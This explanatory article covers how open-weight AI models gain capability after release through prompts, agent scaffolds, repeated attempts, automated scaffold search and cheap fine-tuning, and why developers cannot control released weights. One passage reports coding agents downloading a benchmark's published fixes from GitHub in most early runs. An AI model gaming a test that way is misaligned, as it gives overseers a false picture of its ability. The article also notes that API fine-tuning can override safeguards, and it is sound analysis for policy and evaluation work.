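# Post-training enhancements to open-weight AI models and the difficulty of controlling their spread

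## What open weights are and what can be added after release

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Well-known examples are Llama, from the American company Meta; DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek; and gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. People who download such a model can often make it more capable by writing better instructions for it, connecting it to tools, letting it try a problem many times, or training it a little further on their own examples. These methods cost far less than developing the original model. Because nobody can recall weights once they are published, a developer who releases them is in effect also releasing whatever others later build from them.

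### Weights, training and the FLOP

These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight or parameter. A large language model has billions of weights, which together hold what it has learned. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) identify access to the weights, more than access to the code or data, as the key to repurposing a model.

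Developers set the weights in stages. During pre-training, the network processes enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips such as GPUs. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of data or tasks. It may use worked examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. Inference is the use of the trained model. A user supplies text, and the model produces its reply token by token while the weights stay the same.

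The common unit for all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Two rules of thumb, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses, connect it to the size of a model. For a model with P parameters that processes T tokens:

training ≈ 6 × P × T FLOP

inference ≈ 2 × P × T FLOP

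Fine-tuning can take far less compute than pre-training, as an example from 2023 shows. Meta trained a 13-billion-parameter version of its LLaMA model on a trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Another group then created Orca by fine-tuning a model of this kind on 6 million detailed answers, with four passes through the set. At roughly 1,000 tokens an answer, that is 24 billion tokens and about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or some 2.5 percent of the original training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made this estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and checked it against the hardware use that the Orca group reported, which was 20 GPUs for 200 hours. Inference takes far less compute still. One 1,000-token reply from the same model takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, so pre-training used as much compute as roughly three billion replies.

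Larger models take much more computing to train. For DeepSeek-V3, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours at a cost of $5.6 million. That cost covers only the final training run. Developers spend more on the rest of their research computing, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialized labor.

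### Open weights, open source and hosted access

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. A user can then see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, as well as the finished text.

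A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Users reach it through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests. Users send and receive text but cannot see any filters or additional models in between. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API, so customers can adapt a model without having a copy of it.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", although companies and journalists often use it for any downloadable model. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has published a definition for AI that requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, all under open licenses. Whether information about the data should be enough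 remains in dispute. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems released with everything needed to reproduce them, such as the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2. Most prominent releases fall well short of that because their developers withhold the training data and the training code.

Under the European Union's AI Act, models with an open-source license may be exempt from some reporting and oversight rules, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) connects this with "open-washing", the practice of claiming openness for its reputational or legal advantages. The distinction between open source and open weights matters less than one might expect for later enhancement, because an outsider can improve a copy of a model with only the weights and some code to run them. The data and training code are needed only to rebuild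 the model from scratch. License terms are also a weak barrier. Özcan and colleagues mention that Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese users allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway.

### What a developer gives up and what users gain

While a model runs only on machines its developer controls, the developer can check requests for abuse, ban the people responsible, fix a safeguard when someone gets around it, and, as a last resort, take the model offline. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in its summer 2026 analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these options are permanently lost once the weights are public.

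A copy of a model on a private computer sends nothing back, so the developer cannot see how it is used or trace a harmful result to a person, and has no account to close. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who hold the old one need not switch. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards as a real obstacle for casual users, but determined users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. The framework, written jointly by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, cites Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened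 access and offered an API, and published the full weights last.

Hosted models also have weaknesses. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's safeguards, and that providers have only a limited view of what their customers ultimately do. Someone might also steal closed weights. But a developer who discovers a problem can do a good deal about it in a hosted model and almost nothing in a downloaded one.

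Open weights give users things that hosted access cannot. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines and run the model where there is no reliable connection. They can adapt it to work that its developer had no commercial reason to support; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of under-resourced minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. They pay only for computing. AISI adds that the model is a dependable base, because no provider can change or discontinue it. Because release is irreversible, however, the developer also cannot impose a safety fix on someone misusing the model. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models function internally, and AISI's own transparency team depends on such access.

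*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both benefits and risks of open-weight models, and adds that advanced ones are only several months behind the leading closed models. How governments should respond is contested. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

### Two meanings of "post-training"

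The term "post-training" can be confusing because AI companies use it for a stage of their own work that happens before release. In this stage, they train a pre-trained model to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse certain requests. Post-training once took little compute, but this is no longer true. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI says the likely reason for the drop is that OpenAI focused on post-training, where additional spending brought better returns at the time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly suggests, based on fitted scaling laws, that a small budget is better spent on more pre-training, but that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the budget grows.

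*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's account of a mid-sized model, reports that pre-training took most of the GPU-hours. Post-training lasted about nine days, and the team had to run each stage several times to find settings that worked, because the theory for predicting them is less developed than it is for pre-training. An outsider who downloads the finished weights gets the result of those trials without paying for them.

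The training an outsider adds can be modest. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that an existing model with 30 billion parameters reached the level of an olympiad gold medal in mathematical reasoning after it was trained on 338,000 worked solutions and then given 200 steps of reinforcement learning. For comparison, the paper cites another model of the same size, whose developers used about 26.6 million examples. That model was also meant to chat, write software and use tools, so the comparison somewhat overstates the efficiency of the smaller effort, though someone who wants only one skill does not need those other abilities.

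Davidson and colleagues use "post-training enhancement" for any technique that improves a model after its initial training, and their survey includes the instruction training that companies do themselves. The term needs a narrower sense for open weights, because the important enhancements are those that other people apply after release, when the developer can no longer track the model.

### How the concern took shape in 2023

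The argument that such additions matter for public policy dates largely from two papers published in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It describes three obstacles to regulating the most capable models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a deployed model can fail, and models spread quickly. Under the first, it discusses "post-deployment enhancements", modifications made after a model's initial deployment that can produce unaccounted-for jumps in capability. For instance, users had discovered that some models solved problems better when simply told to reason step by step, and others had connected models to calculators and search engines. The paper compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on her tools.

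Anderljung and colleagues observed that a developer may not know how important it was to contain a model until the model is already public. The leak of LLaMA had shown how little time a developer might have to find out. Meta announced the model in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the files on several websites, in breach of the terms. Anderljung and colleagues recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments when new enhancement techniques appear, and update their safeguards to match. This is workable for a hosted model, but a developer that has released open weights has no way to apply the results of a new assessment to the copies already in circulation.

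Later in 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a broad range of enhancements and estimated how much each improved performance and how much computing it required. They sorted the enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds (programs that structure a model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it), methods for choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Based on other groups' published results rather than their own experiments, they judged the gains to be large relative to the cost. They estimated that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. The compute for training GPT-4 had cost around $50 million. Far more organizations could enhance a leading model than the few that could train one. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would not cover most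 of this activity.

That asymmetry needs two qualifications. First, the percentages cover computing but not labor, which can be considerable. One of the surveyed techniques required people to grade 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds a step. Second, the largest open-weight models require substantial hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who do not modify the weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. But a professional team can publish its modified version for ordinary users to download, so the number of people who can use an enhancement may exceed the number who can make it.

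Some techniques that outsiders used to improve models in 2023 are now built into the models. Companies train models to reason in explicit steps, so a prompt that asks for this probably adds less than it once did, while a scaffold can do more with models that can plan and use tools. The survey's figures therefore cannot be assumed to apply to current models. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights today faces three questions: how much capability other people can add after release, and at what cost; how fast the weights and the methods for improving them spread; and how much of this a developer or regulator can find out before release.

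## Prompts, agent scaffolds and repeated attempts

Prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts all improve a model without changing its weights. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call the improvement from extra computation at inference "inference gain" and the improvement from prompts, tools, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning "systems gain". The two gains often occur together because most scaffolds also make the model produce more text.

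### Prompts

Few-shot prompting means placing a few solved examples before the question. The examples show the model what kind of answer the user expects, and they affect only that run. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Meta-Harness* with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on three classification tasks: naming a disease from its symptoms, naming the criminal charge that fits a case description, and predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. Average accuracy was 27.4 percent without examples, 34.3 percent with eight, and 40.8 percent with every example available. Over half of the total improvement came from the legal task, where the model must choose among 215 charges and its accuracy rose from 7 to 29 percent. The examples probably helped by showing which charges exist and how the dataset words them. On the chemistry task, accuracy rose only from 12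 to 15 percent.

Adding examples can also lower accuracy, as it did on seven of nine further datasets when Lee and colleagues went from 32 examples to the full set. Long prompts also take more compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that few-shot prompting multiplied inference compute by between 5 and 50 in three cases.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so it does more in a longer reply, and later tokens can build on results written out earlier. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this costs about ten times as much as a direct answer. With current reasoning models, users mostly choose how much of this reasoning to pay for.

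### The agent loop

A prompt gets one reply, but in many tasks the right next action depends on the result of the last one. An agent scaffold deals with this by calling the model over and over. Stripped down, it looks like this:

```
memory = goal + description of the tools
repeat up to 100 times:
    output = model(memory)
    if output is a final answer:
        return output
    observation = run the tool call in output
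    memory = memory + output + observation
return "step limit reached"
```

Suppose the goal is to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold puts the goal into memory along with a description of the available tools, such as a command line. This memory is text, and the scaffold sends all of it to the model. The model replies with reasoning and a tool call, perhaps a command that searches the code for the name of a function. The scaffold runs the command, and the list of files it returns is the observation. The scaffold adds the model's output and the observation to the memory and calls the model again. The model's next command might open one of the files, and later ones might edit it and run the project's tests. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

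The model retains no information between calls, so the scaffold has to include whatever the model needs from earlier steps in the text it sends. This history grows with every step, so each new step takes more computation.

mini-SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold for coding tasks, is close to this bare loop. It gives the model a command line as its only tool and does not manage the history. Products such as OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code add special tools for searching and editing files, lengthy standing instructions, and automatic summaries of older history. *Pairing Matters* (2026) contrasts these loops, in which the model chooses each action, with fixed repair pipelines, in which the program sets the order of the stages and the model only produces each stage's output. A pipeline is more predictable, but a loop lets the model change its plan when a search turns up something unexpected.

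### Plans, context management and helpers

Scaffold developers have extended the loop with explicit planning, context management and subagents. In explicit planning, the model writes a short to-do list, and the scaffold puts the list back into the prompt at each step so that the model does not lose track of the goal among hundreds of tool results. In context management, the scaffold shortens or summarizes old material as the history approaches the limit of the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. Subagents are further copies of the model that take on part of the job. Each starts with an empty history, runs its own loop, and reports back to the main agent.

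Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added such components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. They measured the effect on ProgramBench, whose 200 tasks each require writing a complete program that reproduces the behavior of an existing one. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for two strong models.

| Addition to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
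|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| To-do list | small gain | small gain |
| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| General subagents (design, testing, repair and so on) | loss | loss |
| Subagents made for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The task-specific subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared the copy against it, and reviewed the result before submission. Without any additions, the agent often tested the original far too much or hardly at all. When rebuilding jq, a tool for processing data files, the bare agent ran the original 133 times and its copy passed 25 percent of the tests. With all the components, the agent ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68 percent. For calcurse, a calendar program, the bare agent ran the original 3 times and its copy passed 62 percent,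 while the full version ran it 45 times and its copy passed 75 percent. Hu and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations, but the results make it plausible that better-directed testing accounts for much of the gain.

The loss Hu and colleagues found from context compression seems to conflict with *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), which found a large benefit. Lewis gave a coding agent a window of only 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one scaffold. One sent the full conversation in order, and the other shortened old tool results as the window filled and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version completed 72 of 169 tasks, against 43 for the first. The results probably differ because Hu and colleagues allowed a history of 350,000 tokens before compression began, so the agent could have kept many details that it later needed, whereas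 Lewis's window was too small to keep everything. People who run open-weight models on modest hardware are more likely to have a small window like Lewis's, because a long context takes up a lot of memory on the chip.

### How errors compound

Small error rates matter a great deal in a long loop. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability s independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ. For 32 steps at 95 percent each:

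0.95³² ≈ 0.19

An agent that gets 19 out of 20 steps right therefore finishes the task only 19 percent of the time. Now add a check after every step that catches half of the errors, and let the agent retry once whenever the check catches one. If the retry also succeeds 95 percent of the time, then:

success of one step = 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.974

success of the task = 0.974³² ≈ 0.43

A fairly poor check more than doubles the success rate. A better model has a similar effect, since a 99 percent success rate per step would give 72 percent for the whole task. This is the main reason modest improvements in a model or scaffold can produce large jumps in success on long tasks.

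The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that failure at one step does not affect the next, and that mistakes cannot be repaired later. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. An agent that misreads its goal early may get everything afterwards wrong, while another run has no errors. When errors cluster like this, more runs succeed than the formula predicts for the same average error rate. But clustering also makes checks less effective, because the misunderstanding that caused an error is likely to affect the check and the retry too. If retries succeed only half the time, the 43 percent drops to 29 percent.

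Checks that use information from outside the model suffer less from this problem. *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (2026) describes a simple scaffold that runs a model's code and returns any errors for repair. On nine benchmarks that involve turning a problem description into a solvable mathematical model, the scaffold substantially improved on direct answers for Qwen models with more than a billion parameters.

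### Repeated attempts

A user can also have the model start over. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. Researchers measure this as "pass@k", the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

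But an average of 20 percent does not guarantee this result. A model might solve half of the problems in a set 40 percent of the time and never solve the other half. Its average would still be 20 percent, but ten attempts at each problem would solve only about 50 percent of the set. A thousand attempts would do no better, because repetition helps only with problems that the model sometimes gets right.

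Even then, a correct answer among ten candidates is useful only if the user can identify it. A computer can check a program against a good set of tests, or a proof written in a formal language, so users get nearly the full benefit in those areas. Elsewhere, the scaffold needs another way to choose.

Majority voting picks the most common answer from repeated attempts. According to *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), it suits problems whose final answer a program can easily extract from each response. Voting works well if the model's mistakes are scattered. A correct answer that appears in only 20 percent of attempts will still win if no single wrong answer appears more often. But if one wrong answer appears in 30 percent of attempts, more attempts make that answer more likely to win.

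Another option is best-of-N selection, in which a verifier scores N candidates and the scaffold returns the one with the highest score. The verifier may be a separately trained model or the same model with a different prompt. The verifier's errors limit how accurate the selected answers can be. If a model is right 20 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts all correct answers and one in ten wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts it will accept about 20 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. An accepted answer is right about 71 percent of the time, no matter how many attempts the model makes. Davidson and colleagues estimated that having a verifier rate 100 candidate solutions used about 200 times as much inference compute as generating a single answer.

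Small models can be poor judges of their own work. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), choosing among its own candidates in a text-based game did not help Qwen3-4B-Instruct on average (−0.22 points). Using a Kimi model as the judge added only 1.21 points. On the hardest levels, the success rate stayed at zero with either judge because no candidate was good enough to select.

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, got much more out of a closely related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, by having it combine solutions. In their main experiments, the model first writes 16 independent solutions. The scaffold then draws 16 random groups of four from this pool and asks the model to write one improved solution from each group. The 16 new solutions replace the old pool, and the process continues until there have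 been ten rounds of writing. One solution chosen at random from the last pool is the answer. No outside verifier takes part, and a wrong solution can still contribute a correct intermediate step. Their scores, in percent, for two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of programming problems were:

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 |
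| Many attempts, filtered by the model's own judgment | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 |
| One solution, revised repeatedly | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 |
| Majority voting | 68.3 | 35.0 | not applicable |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 |

With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are much stronger when each model gets a single attempt. The comparison with filtering and voting is fairly fair in terms of computation, because Venkatraman and colleagues allowed all three methods 160 generations, though self-aggregation also has to process earlier solutions. They allowed repeated revision only ten generations. The two mathematics sets contain only 30 problems each. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, majority voting did slightly better than self-aggregation (48.2 against 47.4 percent).

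The gains are also limited, consistent with the arithmetic above. Over the rounds, the success rate of a single solution rose towards pass@16, the share of problems for which the pool contained at least one correct answer. Combining solutions thus helps find and spread what is already in the pool, but the model must first produce something correct.

If each solution is 10,000 tokens long, writing and reading them all for one problem takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is far more than a single attempt takes, but only about a millionth of the compute used to pre-train the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

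### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers measure how much the scaffold contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the program around it, and some of the differences they report are very large. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists coding-task scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o that range from 23.2 percent with the scaffold SWE-agent to 38.8 percent with Agentless. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher with a scaffold by its developer, xAI, than with SWE-agent.

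Scores for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer closed model, vary even more between scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, Lee and colleagues list leaderboard scores from 58.0 percent in Claude Code to 81.8 percent in a scaffold called ForgeCode. They could not reproduce the higher score from ForgeCode's public code, but the model also scored above 70 percent in several other scaffolds.

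Other studies find that the choice of scaffold hardly matters. In the most careful one, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models, including several from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, in the scaffolds Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, because an agent does not solve the same tasks every time. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the scaffold changed a median of 13 percent of outcomes, the same as rerunning the original scaffold. Switching the model changed 26 percent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, even though Claude Code is an elaborate commercial product and mini-SWE-agent is close to the bare loop.

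The exceptions depended on the combination of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, likely because some of the model's replies hit a length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue. This happened at the end of 34 runs, and 33 of them failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A scaffold that suits one open-weight model may therefore be a poor choice for another.

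Liu and Han also explain why earlier differences may have looked bigger than they were. Most studies ran each combination only once, but scores from ten identical runs on this benchmark can differ by as much as 6 points. Some scaffolds were also poorly connected to the test. In one comparison that spanned 27.4 points, the same scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. Internet access can also distort results. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

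Two further comparisons had similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a test of the open-weight models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7 percent, and differences between scaffolds 0.3 percent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which uses longer AI research tasks, finds that the best result from three runs barely depended on the scaffold. The average of the three runs varied more, especially for the open-weight Kimi-K2.7-Code, which scored about 0.05 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 in two other scaffolds than in Claude Code. A better-suited scaffold helped that model mainly by reducing the number of bad runs.

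The scaffold can also affect how a model fails. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Both models tended to fail because of faulty reasoning in Goose, poor verification or too many turns in OpenHands, and idle loops that used up the time in OpenCode.

These results can be reconciled. All three scaffolds in Liu and Han's study let the model act, see the result and try again. They found that refining a scaffold beyond this loop adds little on bug repair, but did not measure how the models would do without the loop. The large differences come mostly from cases where a scaffold fits the model or the task badly, or where someone has tuned it closely to both.

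### Automated search for better scaffolds

Since a scaffold is ordinary code, a coding agent can write and improve one. Lee and colleagues built a system for this called Meta-Harness. Given a fixed model M and a set of tasks, it looks for the scaffold H with the highest expected score:

H* = the H that maximizes E[score of M running in H]

The search begins with a few existing scaffolds. In each round, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, reads the code, scores and full run logs of earlier candidates, works out why they failed, and writes new ones. The system tests these on a set of search tasks and stores their code, scores and logs for the next round. A typical search evaluates about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

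On the three classification tasks described earlier, gpt-oss-120b scored 48.6 percent with the resulting scaffold on test questions not used in the search. It scored 40.8 percent when shown every example and 40.9 percent with the best scaffold designed by people. The new scaffold added 11,400 tokens of context, compared with 50,800 for the best human design. When the coding agent saw only code and scores, its median candidate scored 34.6 percent on the search tasks, compared with 50.0 percent when it could read everything, including the logs. On nine datasets not used in the search, the scaffold still came first on average, but its lead over the best human design shrank to 2.9 points.

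Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *StarHarness*, report larger gains on office and IT work, such as diagnosing failures in a computer system or processing invoices. Their system searched for better scaffolds, using GPT-5.4 both to design them and as the model tested in them. They then used the finished scaffolds with smaller models, without further search. Qwen3.5-27B went from 25.6 to 70.0 percent on the diagnosis benchmark. Qwen3.6-27B went from 18.2 to 38.8 percent on one of the other two benchmarks and from 48.2 to 75.5 percent on the other. GPT-5.4 itself improved by 15 to 32 points on tasks that were not used in the search. Someone with an open-weight model can thus benefit from a search that another group paid for and ran with a stronger, closed model.

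Most of the 21 changes that the system accepted repaired tools that rejected slightly malformed requests, spelled out unwritten rules of the simulated company, or told the agent which date to treat as today. This suggests that the default scaffold had been holding the models back. On one of the three benchmarks, OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose scaffold that already cleans up malformed requests, scored 41.7 percent without any search. The evolved scaffold scored 43.7 percent, 20 points above the default, so an existing scaffold could already provide most of that gain.

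Searching for a better scaffold may help little when the original is already good. In *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), an optimized scaffold raised a 27-billion-parameter search agent's accuracy on new questions from 26.8 to 28.6 percent. The search can also overfit the scaffold to the test. Meta-Harness achieved the highest score of any agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, but Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so the result is weaker evidence of how the scaffold would perform on new ones. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) proposes a general design for self-improving scaffolds that includes checks against this kind of overfitting.

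Better scaffolds could make a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, or enable it to solve new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used repeated attempts to distinguish these effects. They optimized a scaffold for gpt-oss-20b with Meta-Harness and tested it on 100 legal questions. In a single attempt, it raised accuracy by 25 points over simple few-shot prompting and put the small model 16 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b in the basic scaffold. With 64 attempts, the gain over few-shot prompting was only 3 points, and the larger model was ahead by 4. The scaffold had mainly made the small model more reliable on questions it could already solve. The model had solved 53 questions at least once before the optimization, and afterwards it solved 49 of those and 7 new ones.

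A scaffold can help more when it brings in new information. One of Kim and colleagues' questions was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The basic scaffold for Qwen3-8B used its second search to repeat the question, and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold searched for the person named in the first search's results. It found the article 125 times, and the model answered correctly 122 times. But such gains were too rare on the hardest questions in that set to change the overall result. Over 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 71 percent of those questions with the basic scaffold and 71 to 73 percent with the optimized ones, while Qwen3-32B solved 78 percent with the basic scaffold.

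Even so, making a model succeed more consistently is very useful in practice. Few users will run a model 64 times and check every answer, and success on a long task depends heavily on the reliability of each step.

### Where the gains run out

Weak models often cannot make use of a complicated scaffold. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, with the more complicated OpenCode across ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On bug repair, the original DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode and stopped after about 9 steps on average, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent. The later DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 gained more. On ProgramBench, where an agent has to keep track of a whole program over a long run, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode.

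Strong models need less help from a scaffold with familiar work. Hu and colleagues cite public leaderboard figures in which OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own bug-repair tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 34.3 percent in OpenCode and 33.7 percent in mini-SWE-agent. They suspect that developers now train models on this type of task, so the models already have habits that a scaffold once had to supply. Liu and Han similarly found that removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, or going back to a year-old version of Claude Code, changed Claude Opus 5's results by no more than one task in 45.

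A scaffold can therefore become redundant for one job while becoming useful for a harder one. Goemans and colleagues expect this pattern to continue. They think basic tools help less as models improve, but elaborate systems with many tools and several agents can help more because only capable models can use them properly. The ProgramBench results support this, although they cover only two model families and one pair of scaffolds.

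Running costs are hard to predict. Liu and Han found that a solved task cost 4.28 yuan with GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, without a detectable difference in the number of tasks solved. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps instead of 104 and each step added to the history. Failed runs also tend to be longer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, because agents that were making no progress tended to keep going.

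Some skills are also hard to supply through a scaffold. *WHALE* (2026) compares improving the scaffold alone with training the weights alone. The two methods did about equally well on questions that require searching for information, but training was clearly better in mathematics and chess puzzles. Doing both beat the better single method by 8 to 10 points in all three areas.

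## Cheap further training of released models

A scaffold can change the text a model receives and what happens to its output, but the model still processes that text in the same way. Further training changes the model's weights, and so the probability it gives each possible next token. The change lasts and takes up no room in the prompt. The training data can also be far larger than any prompt. The 24 billion tokens in Orca's training set would fill a 350,000-token context window almost 70,000 times. These differences probably help explain why training did better than scaffolds in mathematics and chess, where a model mainly needs to get better at the individual steps.

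### Fine-tuning on worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning starts with pairs of prompts and good answers. A clinic that wants a model to write medical notes might collect transcripts of consultations and the notes that doctors wrote from them. During training, the model reads the transcript and the first part of the note, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token the doctor actually wrote:

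loss = −log(probability of the correct token)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 10 percent, the loss is 2.3. At 50 percent it is 0.7. The program then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

After many such adjustments, the model tends to write notes like the ones in the examples. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, so the result is a new file as large as the original.

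Memory is the main obstacle to further training. A common setup needs about 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 gigabytes, the full memory of fourteen 80-gigabyte chips. The intermediate results of the calculation take up additional memory.

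### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which a team at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. A model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

W′ = W + B × A

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, so it contains 67,108,864 parameters. With a rank of 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain:

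2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 parameters

This is 0.4 percent of the number of entries in W. Each of the 16 rows of A responds to one pattern in the matrix's input, and the matching column of B determines what to add to the output when that pattern appears. LoRA therefore works well if a new task requires only a few such changes to each matrix. It may fall short of full fine-tuning when the training data contains a lot of new material.

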